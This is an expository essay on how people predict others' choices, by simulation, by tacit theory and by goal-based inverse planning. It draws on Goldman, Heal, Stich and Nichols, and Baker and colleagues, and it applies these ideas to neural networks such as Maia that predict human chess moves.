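# Why simulation-based prediction requires a predictor that resembles its target

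## Three ways to predict what someone will do

People constantly predict what others will do, such as whether a driver will give way or how a colleague will take bad news. Philosophers and psychologists call this ability mindreading, folk psychology or theory of mind, and they have argued since the 1980s about how it works. One view is that people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. The rival view is that they apply stored knowledge about how minds behave. A third approach starts from what the other person is trying to achieve. Using oneself as a model requires one's own mind to behave like the other person's. How strict this requirement is, and whether the other methods avoid it, matters for psychology and, more recently, for artificial neural networks, which predict human choices and writing although nobody designed them to think as humans do.

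*Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997) gives the simple case of a chess player who wants to know his opponent's next move. Suppose the position contains a trap in which the opponent can take an undefended pawn with her queen but will then lose the queen three moves later. Call the player making the forecast the predictor and his opponent the target. Each has a decision process, the steps by which an agent gets from beliefs and desires to a choice.

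The predictor can imagine himself in her place. He supposes that her pieces are his, that he wants to win with them and that he has noticed what she has noticed, and then he chooses a move. If he would take the pawn, he predicts that she will take it. This method is called simulation. It means predicting a target by running one's own decision process on the target's supposed beliefs and desires, without acting on the result. Stich and Nichols, who are critics of the idea, describe in *Folk Psychology* (1992) the machinery it would need. Ordinarily a person's beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which passes its decision to the systems that control movement. In simulation the decision system runs "off-line", which means that its link to movement is cut and it takes in pretend beliefs and desires instead of real ones. Its output is used as the prediction. The predictor has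 to be able to choose chess moves, but he doesn't have to know how he chooses them. Nor does he need general information about what makes people tick, because he goes through the process for them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

He could also predict her move without considering what he would play himself. He may know that beginners take whatever is free, that experienced players distrust gifts, and that this opponent lost a queen in the same way last month. He can make a forecast from these generalisations and a few facts about her, much as he would predict that a pan of water will boil. Someone who had never played chess could do the same with a good enough list. This is theory-based prediction, which uses stored knowledge of how minds work and does not run the predictor's own decision process. The knowledge need not be conscious. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*,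 compares it to grammar. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ill-formed without being able to state the rule it breaks, and people may likewise hold a tacit set of laws that link mental states to one another, to perception and to behaviour. Some of the stored information may also be false, as Stich and Nichols allow in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*. Defenders of the theory-based account disagree about where the knowledge comes from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, some hold that children build it up as scientists do, revising it when predictions fail, and others that it matures in an innate part of the mind dedicated to psychology.

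Stich and Nichols illustrate the contrast with an aeronautical engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can work it out on paper from aerodynamic theory, or she can put a scale model in a wind tunnel and watch. Testing the model requires much less theory, but the model has to share the right properties with the plane.

The predictor can ask which available move best serves the opponent's goals, without considering either player's habits. She wants to win, and taking the pawn would lose her queen, so he predicts that she will leave it alone. This method, goal-based inference, assumes that the target pursues goals efficiently. He can also use it to infer her goals from her behaviour. If she declines the pawn and offers to exchange queens in a level position, he may conclude that she would be happy with a draw. The mathematical form of this inference, inverse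 planning, finds the goals most likely to have produced the observed actions.

So the same board can yield different forecasts, depending on the method. A careless predictor who simulates expects her to take the pawn, and a careful one who reasons from her goal expects her to refuse it. But the methods overlap, because a predictor who reasons from her goal must still work out which move serves it. He could do this with his own ability to plan or with a stored model of how people plan. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, points out that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who developed inverse planning, accept that either would fit their data. Gordon prefers the view that predictors use their own ability to plan, because a brain that can already plan doesn't need to acquire and store a theory of planning if it can use itself as a stand-in for other, similar systems.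 This argument depends on the similarity, since a brain surrounded by creatures that planned quite differently would still need a theory of how they plan.

### Where the simulation theory came from

The idea that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to David Hume and Adam Smith's eighteenth-century writings on sympathy. The modern theory dates from 1986, when Robert Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism" (reprinted in 2003). Both argued against the assumption, then widespread in philosophy and cognitive science, that we ordinarily understand other people by using a tacit theory. Heal complained in her paper that on this assumption we view other people as we view "stars, clouds or geological formations", as complicated objects with hidden insides.

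Gordon began with self-prediction. To predict what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement, he imagines hearing them and decides, in pretence, what to do, without consulting a record of how he usually reacts. He extended this method to other people, provided that the predictor adjusts for relevant differences between himself and them. In 1989, Alvin Goldman made the idea more mechanical by distinguishing simulations driven by a theory from simulations driven by a process. He used this distinction to answer Daniel Dennett's objection that a person who pretends to be a bridge still needs to know engineering to predict what the bridge will do.

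### Three things that "resembles" can mean

On Stich and Nichols's account, simulation gives good forecasts if the predictor's decision-making system is similar to the target's and the pretend inputs are close to the target's real beliefs and desires. Two systems can be similar in more than one way, and these ways are usually distinguished using David Marr's levels of description. Marr, a vision researcher, argued in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the system does and why, and so which outputs go with which inputs. The algorithmic level covers the form in which the system holds information and the steps it carries out to produce its outputs. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

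A description of a system's function at one level does not determine the level below it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by the probability of each outcome. One system might calculate and compare all the expected values. Another might consider only the most likely outcome and choose the option with the highest payoff in that case. A third might sample a few outcomes and average the results. Either neurons or silicon could carry out any of these procedures. The shortcuts will agree with the full calculation on many choices but differ on others, such as when an unlikely outcome has an enormous payoff.

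If two chess players have chosen the same move in every position where anyone has compared them, they resemble each other in their outputs. Their algorithms may still differ, since one may calculate each line of play several moves deep while the other recalls similar positions from old games. If both calculate, but one is a person and the other a computer, they share an algorithm, at least in outline, and differ in mechanism. Two systems that run the same algorithm from the same starting point will give the same outputs, whatever they are made of. Matching outputs don't guarantee a shared algorithm, though, and players who have agreed on every position compared so far may still disagree on the next one.

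The claim that a predictor must resemble its target is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the level of resemblance. To get one forecast right, a simulation only needs to produce the same output as the target for that input. If the predictor and target also share an algorithm, that is a reason to expect them to keep agreeing on new inputs. A shared physical mechanism is in turn a reason to expect a shared algorithm, which is roughly the situation when one human predicts another.

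Simulation theorists have themselves disagreed over the level at which predictor and target must be alike. Goldman defined simulation mainly by resemblance between the predictor's state and the target's, while Susan Hurley defined it as reuse of the same kind of cognitive mechanism. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry behind Hurley's view. Rosanna, an imaginary super-reasoner, forms a mental image of a yellow banana from a detailed knowledge of vision, without using her visual system. Her image may be just like one that somebody else forms by ordinary visualising, but it seems wrong to say that she has simulated seeing a banana, because she reasoned her way to the image. Heal's counterexample challenges the reuse definition. Suppose that people had two decision mechanisms that followed exactly the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and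 the other for imagined ones. A forecast from the second mechanism would reuse nothing, yet Heal thinks that a definition of simulation should not exclude it merely because of how the brain is wired.

### How a neural network learns to predict people

A neural network is a long calculation. Its input is a set of numbers that encode the situation, such as the pieces on a chessboard. The calculation combines these with many other numbers, called weights, and produces a probability for each possible move. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions.

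To train the network, a program takes a position from a recorded game, runs the calculation, and checks which move the human player made. It then scores the prediction with a number called the loss, typically −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the human's move. The loss is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1, about 0.69 if *p* was 0.5, and zero if *p* was 1. The program works out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats the process with more positions. *Maia-2* (2024) reports a training set of 169 million games, with 9.1 billion positions, for one such network.

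Language models learn in the same way, but from words instead of moves. The network receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights to make the one the writer used more probable. A great deal of text records what people chose to do, so a network that learns to predict text also learns to predict some choices. These include chess moves, because players record their games in a standard notation. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, can continue such a record with humanlike moves, although *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes it as never intended for chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares it with specialised networks on 884,049 positions from fast online games. GPT-3.5 picked the human's move 53.7% of the time and Maia-2 52.0%, although the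 comparison favours GPT-3.5 somewhat, since it had the earlier moves of the game and Maia-2 had only the current position. The paper's own network, Maia-3, reached 57.1%.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), which introduced the first Maia chess networks, distinguishes the question "What move should be played?" from "What move will a human play?". In the paper's tests of the second question, Stockfish, which searches ahead for the strongest move, matched the human's choice 33 to 41% of the time, depending on the version and the players. Leela, whose network learned by playing against itself, reached 46% at best. Maia, which used the same type of network as Leela but trained on human games and did not search ahead, reached over 52% at best.

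An engine in this test is in effect a simulator. It runs its own decision process on the target's position, and the result is used as a forecast, but its process is unlike a human's. Weakening an engine until it loses as often as a beginner does not necessarily make it choose a beginner's moves. Versions of Stockfish that could search only a few moves ahead play worse chess, but the strongest versions were still the best at predicting players of almost every rating.

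### Reusing a decision process and learning one

A person predicting someone else can reuse the decision process he uses for his own choices. An untrained network has no decision process to reuse, so it must learn to predict people from the record of what they did. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the recorded move, so two networks that give the same probabilities score the same, even if they compute them differently. A network might learn steps much like a human player's. It might instead learn a huge number of regularities about which moves players of a given rating make in which kinds of position, or find the strong move first and then adjust for the player's weakness. The question is which method training leads it to learn.

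If a network did learn the human steps, "simulation" might still be the wrong word for what it does. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, considers a predictor who carries a "spare mind" only to try out other people's thoughts on it. By Stich and Nichols's criterion, this counts as theory, because the predictions come from something outside the system that makes the predictor's own decisions. Heal doubts that the classification matters much. A network trained only to forecast human moves would be in a similar position, since it could match its targets at the level of the algorithm without reusing a system that makes its own decisions.

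Accuracy alone does not show what a network has learned. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) examines more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when given a low player rating and the best move when given a high one. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time on average, whichever rating the network was given. When the researchers retrained only the network's final layer to pick the best move, separately for each concept, its success in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 can therefore output a weak player's mistake while still holding much of the information needed to avoid it. A beginner who makes the same mistake may never have seen the threat, or may have seen it and failed to act on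 it, and the recorded move is the same either way.

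## Why simulation works only between similar decision-makers

Daniel Dennett thought that simulating something amounts to applying a theory of it. In 1987 he asked what happens when somebody pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows. What comes to mind depends on what he already knows about bridges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who believes that no bridge can bear more than its own weight. If he imagines a three-ton elephant walking over a two-ton bridge, he will imagine the bridge collapsing. His belief determines what he imagines, so if the belief is false, his prediction may be false too. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different.

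Heal and Goldman accepted the point about bridges but denied that it applies to people. Stich and Nichols explain the difference with their model plane. An engineer who only imagines the model in its wind tunnel has nothing to observe, so she has no basis for a correct forecast unless she already knows how planes behave. But someone who imagines another person in a difficult situation has his own working human mind to observe.

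Davies quotes the two conditions that Goldman set out in 1989. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as, or relevantly similar to, the one that drives the target, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. If both conditions hold, predictor and target will finish in matching states. The predictor doesn't need "a theory of what the routine is, or how it works".

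Let *T* be the target's decision process and *x* her actual beliefs and desires, so that her choice is *T*(*x*). Let *P* be the predictor's decision process and *x′* the beliefs and desires he feeds into it, so that his forecast is *P*(*x′*). If *P* is the same process as *T*, and *x′* is the same as *x*, the forecast must be right, whatever the process is. No predictor's decision process behaves like a bridge, so in Dennett's case the predictor has to use a description of how the bridge behaves, and that description may be wrong.

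This argument also applies to things other than minds. Heal imagines a man who can unhook his heart from the rest of his body, feed it pretend inputs and observe the result. When he learns that somebody has climbed three flights of stairs, he feeds his own heart the matching inputs and predicts that the other person's heart rate will rise to 120 beats a minute. He can do this without knowing any cardiology, as long as his heart is like the other person's. If he were young and fit and the other person had heart disease, his prediction would be wrong, and he couldn't tell from the procedure itself.

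Some everyday predictions that involve no pretence also depend on the predictor being like the target. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) describe a person who can predict what a colleague will get when she adds 123, 456 and 789 by doing the sum himself. He can predict how an Ames room (a distorted room in which a dog can look larger than a man) will look to her by looking through the viewing window first, and he can predict what a drug will do to her by taking it. Stich and Nichols call this actual-situation simulation and consider it uncontroversial. They doubt only that pretend beliefs and desires can drive a person's decision-making as real ones do.

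### Whether the predictor must believe in the likeness

Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that Heal and Goldman's reply reintroduces theory. If simulation works because people are alike, then anyone who simulates another person must assume that they are alike, and this assumption has to come from a general principle about human psychology, which is a small piece of psychological theory. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, takes an example of such a principle from Davies and Tony Stone. If my mental life would be a certain way in some circumstances, then, other things being equal, another person's would be the same way in them.

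A simulation can succeed because two people are alike, even if the predictor has never considered whether they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to salt dissolving in water, which happens because of salt's molecular structure even though salt has no knowledge of chemistry.

This seems correct as an account of what makes a prediction accurate. Whether *P*(*x′*) equals *T*(*x*) depends on the two processes and their inputs, not on the predictor's opinion of how alike they are. But his opinion matters when he chooses a method. To predict a toddler, or a person from a very different culture, he has to decide whether to use his own mind as a model at all, and the simulation can't decide this for him. According to Robins, many simulation theorists, including Heal and Goldman, now accept a background assumption of likeness but hold that the simulation itself runs without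 theory.

Deonna and Nanay, in *Simulation vs. Theory-Theory*, give a further reason to care about the predictor's opinion. They count an episode as simulation only if the imagining justifies the predictor in ascribing the mental state to the target. If justification requires a reason to think that the target is like oneself, Jackson's principle is part of the justification. If it requires only a generally reliable method, the likeness itself is enough. A lucky guess does not qualify on either view. Fisher (2006), in *Does simulation theory really involve simulation?*, makes this part of the meaning of "simulation". For a simulation to succeed other than by accident, the simulating process must reflect significant aspects of the process it simulates.

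### The charge that simulation is tacit theory after all

Robins gives another argument that Goldman's position collapses into theory, based on what it takes to know something tacitly. Gareth Evans proposed an account of tacit knowledge, which Davies developed. A person who correctly pronounces every word that begins with *d* may have memorised each word separately, or a single state inside him may be responsible for all the pronunciations. In the second case, he tacitly knows the rule for *d*. More generally, someone tacitly knows a theory if the causal structure inside him mirrors the theory's logical structure, part for part.

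By this standard the unhooked heart is a theory of hearts, as Heal herself pointed out. Its size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole group of the forecasts its owner makes with it. If illness weakened the muscle, the forecasts in one group would all change together, as they would if someone changed one axiom of an explicit theory. An unhooked mind would be a tacit theory of minds for the same reason.

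In defence of simulation, Davies had suggested that a simulator who wants to know what follows from the target's belief that it is raining should imagine that it is raining, rather than imagine "I believe that it is raining". The simulator then reasons about the weather, without a psychological principle to guide him. Robins describes a later version of this defence by Davies and Stone. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B". He takes on both thoughts himself, concludes A, and predicts that Yvonne believes A. His inference to A follows a rule of logic rather than a generalisation about how people reason.

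Heal was unconvinced, because Vincent starts and ends with a thought about Yvonne's beliefs, whatever happens in between. Robins adds that most predictions involve desires as well as beliefs, and that Vincent must track which are which. If Yvonne wants to visit the zoo and will go if it is sunny, his forecast depends on whether she believes it is sunny or merely wishes it were. Robins concludes that the simulation must use psychological knowledge.

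This conclusion seems too strong. When Vincent plans his own day, he also treats a wish for sunshine differently from a belief that the sun is out, and he doesn't need a theory of wishes and beliefs to do so. The same mental process could distinguish pretend wishes from pretend beliefs.

Even if simulation collapsed into theory, the predictor would still need to resemble the target. If Robins is right, the predictor's own decision process is itself a tacit theory of how people decide, but it is accurate about another person only if she decides in the same way. Heal notes that such a theory seems bound to be true, provided the inner model is similar to the things its owner predicts with it, and that its owner could hardly forget part of it. He would also find it hard to revise. Someone with an ordinary theory can change one generalisation when a forecast fails. Someone who uses himself as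 the theory can't do that without changing how he decides, so the easiest things for him to change are the inputs.

### Getting the inputs right and keeping oneself out

Stich and Nichols note that for the inputs to match, the pretend desires must have the same strength as the target's, as well as the same content. Since both the inputs and the process have to match, a forecast can go wrong in two ways. An input error comes from feeding the wrong beliefs or desires into the simulation, so that *x′* differs from *x*. A process error comes from using a decision process unlike the target's, so that *P* differs from *T*. A chess player who forgets that his opponent has seen the trap makes an input error. If he knows exactly what she has seen and what she wants, but wrongly predicts that she will take a risk because he would, he makes a process error.

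The predictor must also keep his own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of somebody who wants to know how an acquaintance will vote. He first imagines himself in the polling booth, where one candidate seems clearly better to him. Then he remembers things the acquaintance has said, and perhaps how she dresses and what she eats, and tries to imagine the choice from her point of view. To do this he has to set aside his own political preferences, which takes effort. Simulation theorists therefore expect predictors to make egocentric errors, in which they ascribe to others what they would think or want themselves. One example is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what we know.

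Heal persuaded Stich and Nichols that a predictor's beliefs about psychology can affect a prediction made by simulation, which they had once denied. They illustrate how with a woman who is considering a job at a hospital. The predictor knows that she is a devout Catholic and that the hospital performs abortions. If he wrongly thinks that all devout Catholics expect to go to Hell for working in such a place, he gives the simulation a false belief, which is an input error. He may also be furious because he thinks someone deliberately erased his computer files, and while the anger lasts, it may make his decision process differ from hers. Or he may stop searching his memory too soon and miss the consideration that would decide the matter for her. Finally, his inputs and decision process may both be sound and the simulation may give the right answer, but he may reject it because a friend who knows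 her well has told him the opposite.

An egocentric error about what the target believes is weak evidence that the predictor ran a simulation, although defenders of simulation treat egocentric errors as evidence for their view. A predictor who relied on a theory would make many of the same errors. Stich and Nichols imagine that Nichols has to predict who Stich would think becomes president if Bill Clinton died in office. The answer depends on whether Stich believes that Al Gore is the vice-president. The two have never discussed it, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his own belief. Stich and Nichols know of hardly any other serious proposal for how a theory-user could fill such gaps. So theory-based prediction often relies on the predictor and target having similar beliefs, though not on their making decisions in similar ways. Goal-based inference may also rely on a likeness, since it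 can involve what Csibra and Gergely call the equivalence assumption, that the target has the same constraints and preferences as the predictor.

### Which kind of likeness prediction needs

Goldman's phrase "relevantly similar" doesn't specify what has to be similar. Philosophers have mostly approached this question by asking what makes one mental state a simulation of another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main answers.

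On the simplest definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in significant respects, such as its content, its role in thinking or its basis in the brain. If Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and somebody else visualises one, that image simulates Lisa's experience. But resemblance is symmetric, so the definition also implies that Lisa's experience simulates the image, which is clearly wrong. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must be fulfilling one of its functions when it resembles the other. Visual images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, whereas visual experiences don't have the function of resembling images.

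Hurley's definition by reuse identifies simulation according to how the mental states are produced. When Lisa sees a banana, she uses her visual system for its main purpose, and another person who visualises the banana reuses the same kind of system to form an image. Goldman objected that somebody who visualises the Golden Gate Bridge also reuses his visual system, yet nobody would say that he is simulating Lisa's experience of a banana. The Encyclopedia settles on a definition that requires both resemblance and reuse.

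Heal describes a person with two mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and one for imagined beliefs. This person would predict others just as well as anyone else, so the case counts against any definition of simulation that requires reusing the same mechanism. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that it is more economical to suppose that people have only one mechanism. They add that people's real beliefs and desires influence the decisions they make in imagination, which would be hard to explain if a separate mechanism handled everything imaginary. These are good reasons to doubt that people have two mechanisms, but they don't show that a person who did would be worse at predicting others.

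Reuse is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. Heal's second mechanism gives the right forecasts without reusing the first, and the man who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge reuses the right mechanism but learns nothing about what Lisa sees. A predictor needs *P* and *T* to give the same outputs across the range of inputs on which he will make predictions. In Marr's terms, this is likeness at the computational level. The range may be quite narrow. An accountant can predict a colleague's additions by doing the sums himself, even if they would never make the same investment.

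Heal would rather drop talk of mechanisms altogether. She argues that if brain scans showed different areas active in hypothetical and ordinary reasoning, this might count against the off-line account, but it would not show that people have one theory of the possible and another of the actual. Thinking about what might be the case extends the ability to think about what is the case, and she proposes that thinking about another person's thoughts likewise extends the ability to think about their subject matter. The predictor may know some general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But to find out where a particular set of thoughts will lead, he has to think them himself and work through what follows. So on this version too, the predictor must resemble the target, at least in being able to follow her reasoning. Someone who can't do algebra, for example, can't simulate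 how a mathematician will continue a proof.

### Heal's restriction to rational steps

If prediction by simulation means following someone's reasoning, it should fail where there is no reasoning to follow. Heal accepts this and restricts simulation to rational transitions between mental states that represent the world as being some way. Suppose a woman wants sushi and believes she can order it by calling a certain restaurant. A predictor who imagines having the same desire and belief will conclude that she will call. But if he knows only that she has taken a certain drug, he needs information about what the drug does, because no train of thought leads from the drug to her state of mind. Taking the drug himself would not count as simulation in Heal's sense, though Stich and Nichols use the word more broadly.

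The restriction also lets simulation theorists explain systematic mistakes. For instance, people who own a mug demand more money for it than others will give up to get one, and predictors don't foresee this. Heal replies that owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so the owners' attachment isn't rational and nobody should expect simulation to capture it.

Stich and Nichols object that the meaning of "rational" changes to fit whatever people turn out to predict. Heal can't use a strict standard taken from logic or decision theory, because people often correctly predict one another's short cuts and mistakes, so she also allows for decisions made under pressure and by habit. But it is difficult to say which departures from strict rationality are acceptable. Stich and Nichols compare the mug case with a story that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave to subjects in 1982. Mr Crane and Mr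 Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. 96% of the subjects said Mr Tees would be more upset. Stich and Nichols suspect that the subjects were right, although they know of no test. Both men missed their flights through no fault of their own, and it is hard to see why Mr Tees's extra annoyance is more rational than the mug owners' attachment.

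Stich and Nichols make the same point about beliefs. Many people who read a description of Linda, a former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice, judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but in Stich and Nichols's informal trials observers easily predicted the answer. People also often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was faked, but observers do not expect this. Stich and Nichols find no independent reason to call the second mistake more irrational than the first. They sum up Heal's standard as "If we can predict it, it's rational enough; otherwise it isn't."

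The objection is strong, because a restriction that can be adjusted to fit every result can't explain any of them. Stich and Nichols suggest that Heal keep the idea that pretend beliefs and desires engage only some of the mechanisms that real ones engage, but drop the claim that these mechanisms are the rational ones. Only experiments could then show which mechanisms they are. They admit that the amended theory does not predict where people will go wrong, but the rival view, that predictors use an incomplete tacit theory, has the same weakness. In their later reply to Heal, *Rethinking Co-cognition*, they maintain that the known prediction errors still pose a challenge for simulation theorists.

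Under the amendment, the *P* that has to match *T* is now the decision process as it runs off-line. Two people might make identical decisions whenever the choice is real, and one could still mispredict the other because the predictor's process works differently on pretend inputs. A person can make a process error about himself for the same reason. For example, people who imagine owning a mug name a lower selling price than they ask once they have it.

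### How a corrected input can hide a process error

When a forecast fails, the predictor may not be able to tell whether the error came from the inputs or the process. He can usually change only the inputs, and this sometimes corrects the forecast even when the process caused the error.

Suppose the target's decision process values money by its square root, so that £100 is worth 10 to her and £25 is worth 5. She multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The predictor's process is the same except that it values money linearly, so that £100 is worth 100 to him and £25 is worth 25. He knows what sums and probabilities she faces and that she prefers more money to less.

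Suppose a woman values a sum of money at the square root of its amount in pounds, while the man predicting her choice values every pound equally. She has to choose between £40 for sure and a 50% chance of £100, with nothing if she loses. The £40 is worth about 6.3 to her and the gamble is worth 5, so she takes the £40. The predictor puts himself in her place, values the gamble at 50 and the sure sum at 40, and wrongly expects her to gamble.

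After a few such failures, he might decide that she is pessimistic about her luck. He keeps his decision process the same but squares the stated chance of the top prize before using it. A chance of 0.5 becomes 0.25, the gamble is now worth only £25, and he correctly predicts that she will take the £40. This correction works for every choice between a sure sum and a gamble with a single prize. If the sure sum is *s* and the gamble offers a chance *p* of winning *x*, she gambles when *p*√*x* is greater than √*s*. Since neither side can be negative, we can square both to get the equivalent condition that *p*²*x* is greater than *s*, which is the comparison he now makes. He could predict thousands of these choices without an error and still be mistaken about why she makes them, because she believes the chances are exactly as stated.

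She now chooses between £60 for sure and a gamble that pays £100 or £36 at even odds. The £60 is worth about 7.75 to her. The gamble is worth the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, so she gambles. The corrected predictor gives the £100 a chance of 0.25 and the £36 a chance of 0.75. He values the gamble at £25 plus £27, or £52, and wrongly expects her to take the £60.

| Choice | Target | Predictor, uncorrected | Predictor, squaring the chance |
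|---|---|---|---|
| £40, or a 50% chance of £100 | Takes the £40 (6.3 against 5) | Expects the gamble (50 against 40) | Expects the £40 (40 against 25) |
| £70, or an 80% chance of £100 | Takes the £70 (8.4 against 8) | Expects the gamble (80 against 70) | Expects the £70 (70 against 64) |
| £20, or a 50% chance of £100 | Gambles (5 against 4.5) | Expects the gamble (50 against 20) | Expects the gamble (25 against 20) |
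| £60, or £100 or £36 at even odds | Gambles (8 against 7.75) | Expects the gamble (68 against 60) | Expects the £60 (60 against 52) |

In the last row, the predictor would have done better without his correction, but only by luck, since he would still have overvalued the gamble. She values it the same as a sure £64, because the square root of 64 is 8. To get £64 himself, he would have to assume she thinks the probability of winning £100 is 0.4375. That probability would have to be 0.25 if the lower prize were nothing, and it rises towards 0.5 as the lower prize approaches £100. No single rule about her pessimism will work, because the probability he has to attribute to her changes with the prizes even though the stated odds stay the same.

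He could get every choice right by replacing the sums with her values for them, 10 for £100 and 6 for £36. Her values would then count as desires, and his original mistake would become an input error, since the line between input and process depends partly on how one describes the decision. But to make this correction he has to know that she values money by its square root, and he can't learn that by consulting himself. He needs some theory about how she differs from him. As long as he sees only single-prize gambles, his record won't show that he needs it, because squaring the chances hides the process error.

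## Predicting from goals, and what that assumes about the target

Goal-based inference requires less similarity between predictor and target than simulation does, but it still requires some. A man who has never climbed a tree can predict that a cat will climb one to reach a nest. The predictor can rely less on similarity only by making another assumption about the target, which may also be false.

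A predictor needs an assumption because goals and actions don't determine each other. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend in the kitchen. If she wants coffee, she can fill the machine from the tap or from a bottle, and the goal alone doesn't rule out starting with a coffee plant in the garden. If she pours water from a bottle into a cup, she may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Csibra and Gergely compare this with vision, where the same shading can come from a bump or a hollow. People see one or the other because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption works outdoors but can mislead them under artificial light.

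### What each method takes for granted

The quickest way to infer a goal is to use past links between actions and their effects. The predictor assumes that an action aims at whatever it has led to before, and that someone with a familiar goal will pursue it in the familiar way. This is often true, because much of what people do is routine. But if the water is off, the predictor will still expect a friend who wants water to go to the tap, because that is the familiar action. The predictor also can't tell from past links alone which of several familiar effects someone wants. For example, a person who is running may want to work up a sweat or to get to the bus stop.

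A predictor who simulates assumes that the target shares his constraints and preferences (the equivalence assumption). To find the target's goal, he tries candidate goals until his own planning produces the action he saw. He can predict what the target will do when the tap is dry, because he would look for a bottle himself. Csibra and Gergely think simulation may have evolved for following other people's actions as they happen. Simulation fails when the target is obviously different, such as an animal, or when the predictor has never performed the action and perhaps couldn't.

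It also fails when the target has a goal that would not occur to the predictor. Csibra and Gergely imagine a friend who pours hot coffee from one cup into another, washes the empty cup, pours the coffee back, and repeats this several times. An observer who asks what desire would make the friend do this may not find one. If the observer instead asks what the procedure would be good for, he may notice that a cup rinsed in cold water draws heat from the coffee, so the friend is cooling it without diluting it.

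This observer uses the efficiency principle, the assumption that an agent takes the most efficient available way to its goal. He can apply it to targets that are nothing like him, and even infants seem to apply it to moving geometric shapes. It fails if the target acts inefficiently, or if the predictor is wrong about which actions are open to her and how efficient they are. Applying it also takes longer than recalling a past link.

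The efficiency principle requires a lot of background knowledge because, as Clarke points out in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, there is no limit to the facts that might matter. If Bob wants a biscuit, he will reach into the tin, but not if the tin is locked, unless there is a large hole in the back. Clarke doubts that people always reason this way, because they sometimes recognise goals too quickly. Experienced tennis players react to the direction of a serve within 127 milliseconds of the start of the movement. People also use wrist speed and grip to judge whether someone will eat an object, throw it or give it away, apparently without realising it. Clarke admits that the timings are hard to interpret, since some people may have guessed before they had all the information. If Clarke is right, people identify some goals from the look of a movement and need the efficiency principle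 only for the rest.

When one person predicts another in an ordinary situation, simulation and the efficiency principle usually give the same answer because, as Csibra and Gergely note, the predictor is also an agent who normally takes the most efficient action he can find. But a simulation is accurate if the target's decision process behaves like the predictor's, whereas a forecast based on efficiency is accurate if that process behaves like an efficient planner's, whatever the predictor is like.

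### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the efficiency principle into a calculation. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the predictor thought each goal was before he saw anything. P(action | goal) is how likely the target would be to act as she did if she had that goal. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the predictor multiplies the two numbers for each goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. To find P(action | goal), he assumes that cheaper actions are more likely:

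P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−*b* × cost)

The cost is the total for reaching the goal if the target begins with that action. The number *b*, which Baker and colleagues write as β, measures how reliably she takes the lowest-cost action. She almost always does when *b* is very large, and picks at random when it is zero.

Suppose a woman comes out of her office into a hall, where a door on the left leads to a café and a door on the right leads to a library. The predictor assigns equal probability to her wanting either one. If she wants the café and steps left, getting there will take 2 units of effort in total. If she wants the library and steps left, it will take 6, because she will have to come back round a barrier. If she steps right, the café will take 6 units and the library 2.

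She steps left. With *b* at 1, the two weights are exp(−2), or about 0.135, and exp(−6), or about 0.0025, so she would step left 98% of the time if she wanted the café and 2% of the time if she wanted the library. Since both goals were equally likely beforehand, the café is now 98% likely. With *b* at 0.25, she takes the worse route more often, so the step is weaker evidence. The weights are then 0.61 and 0.22, and the café is only 73% likely.

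The predictor can use the result to forecast what she will do when things change. Suppose the café and the library swap premises, so she now has to step right to get coffee. He averages the probability of a right step under each goal, weighted by how likely he thinks each goal is. With *b* at 1, he puts the probability that she will step right at 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96%. With *b* at 0.25, the figure is 61%, because he is less sure what she wants and less sure that she will act on it.

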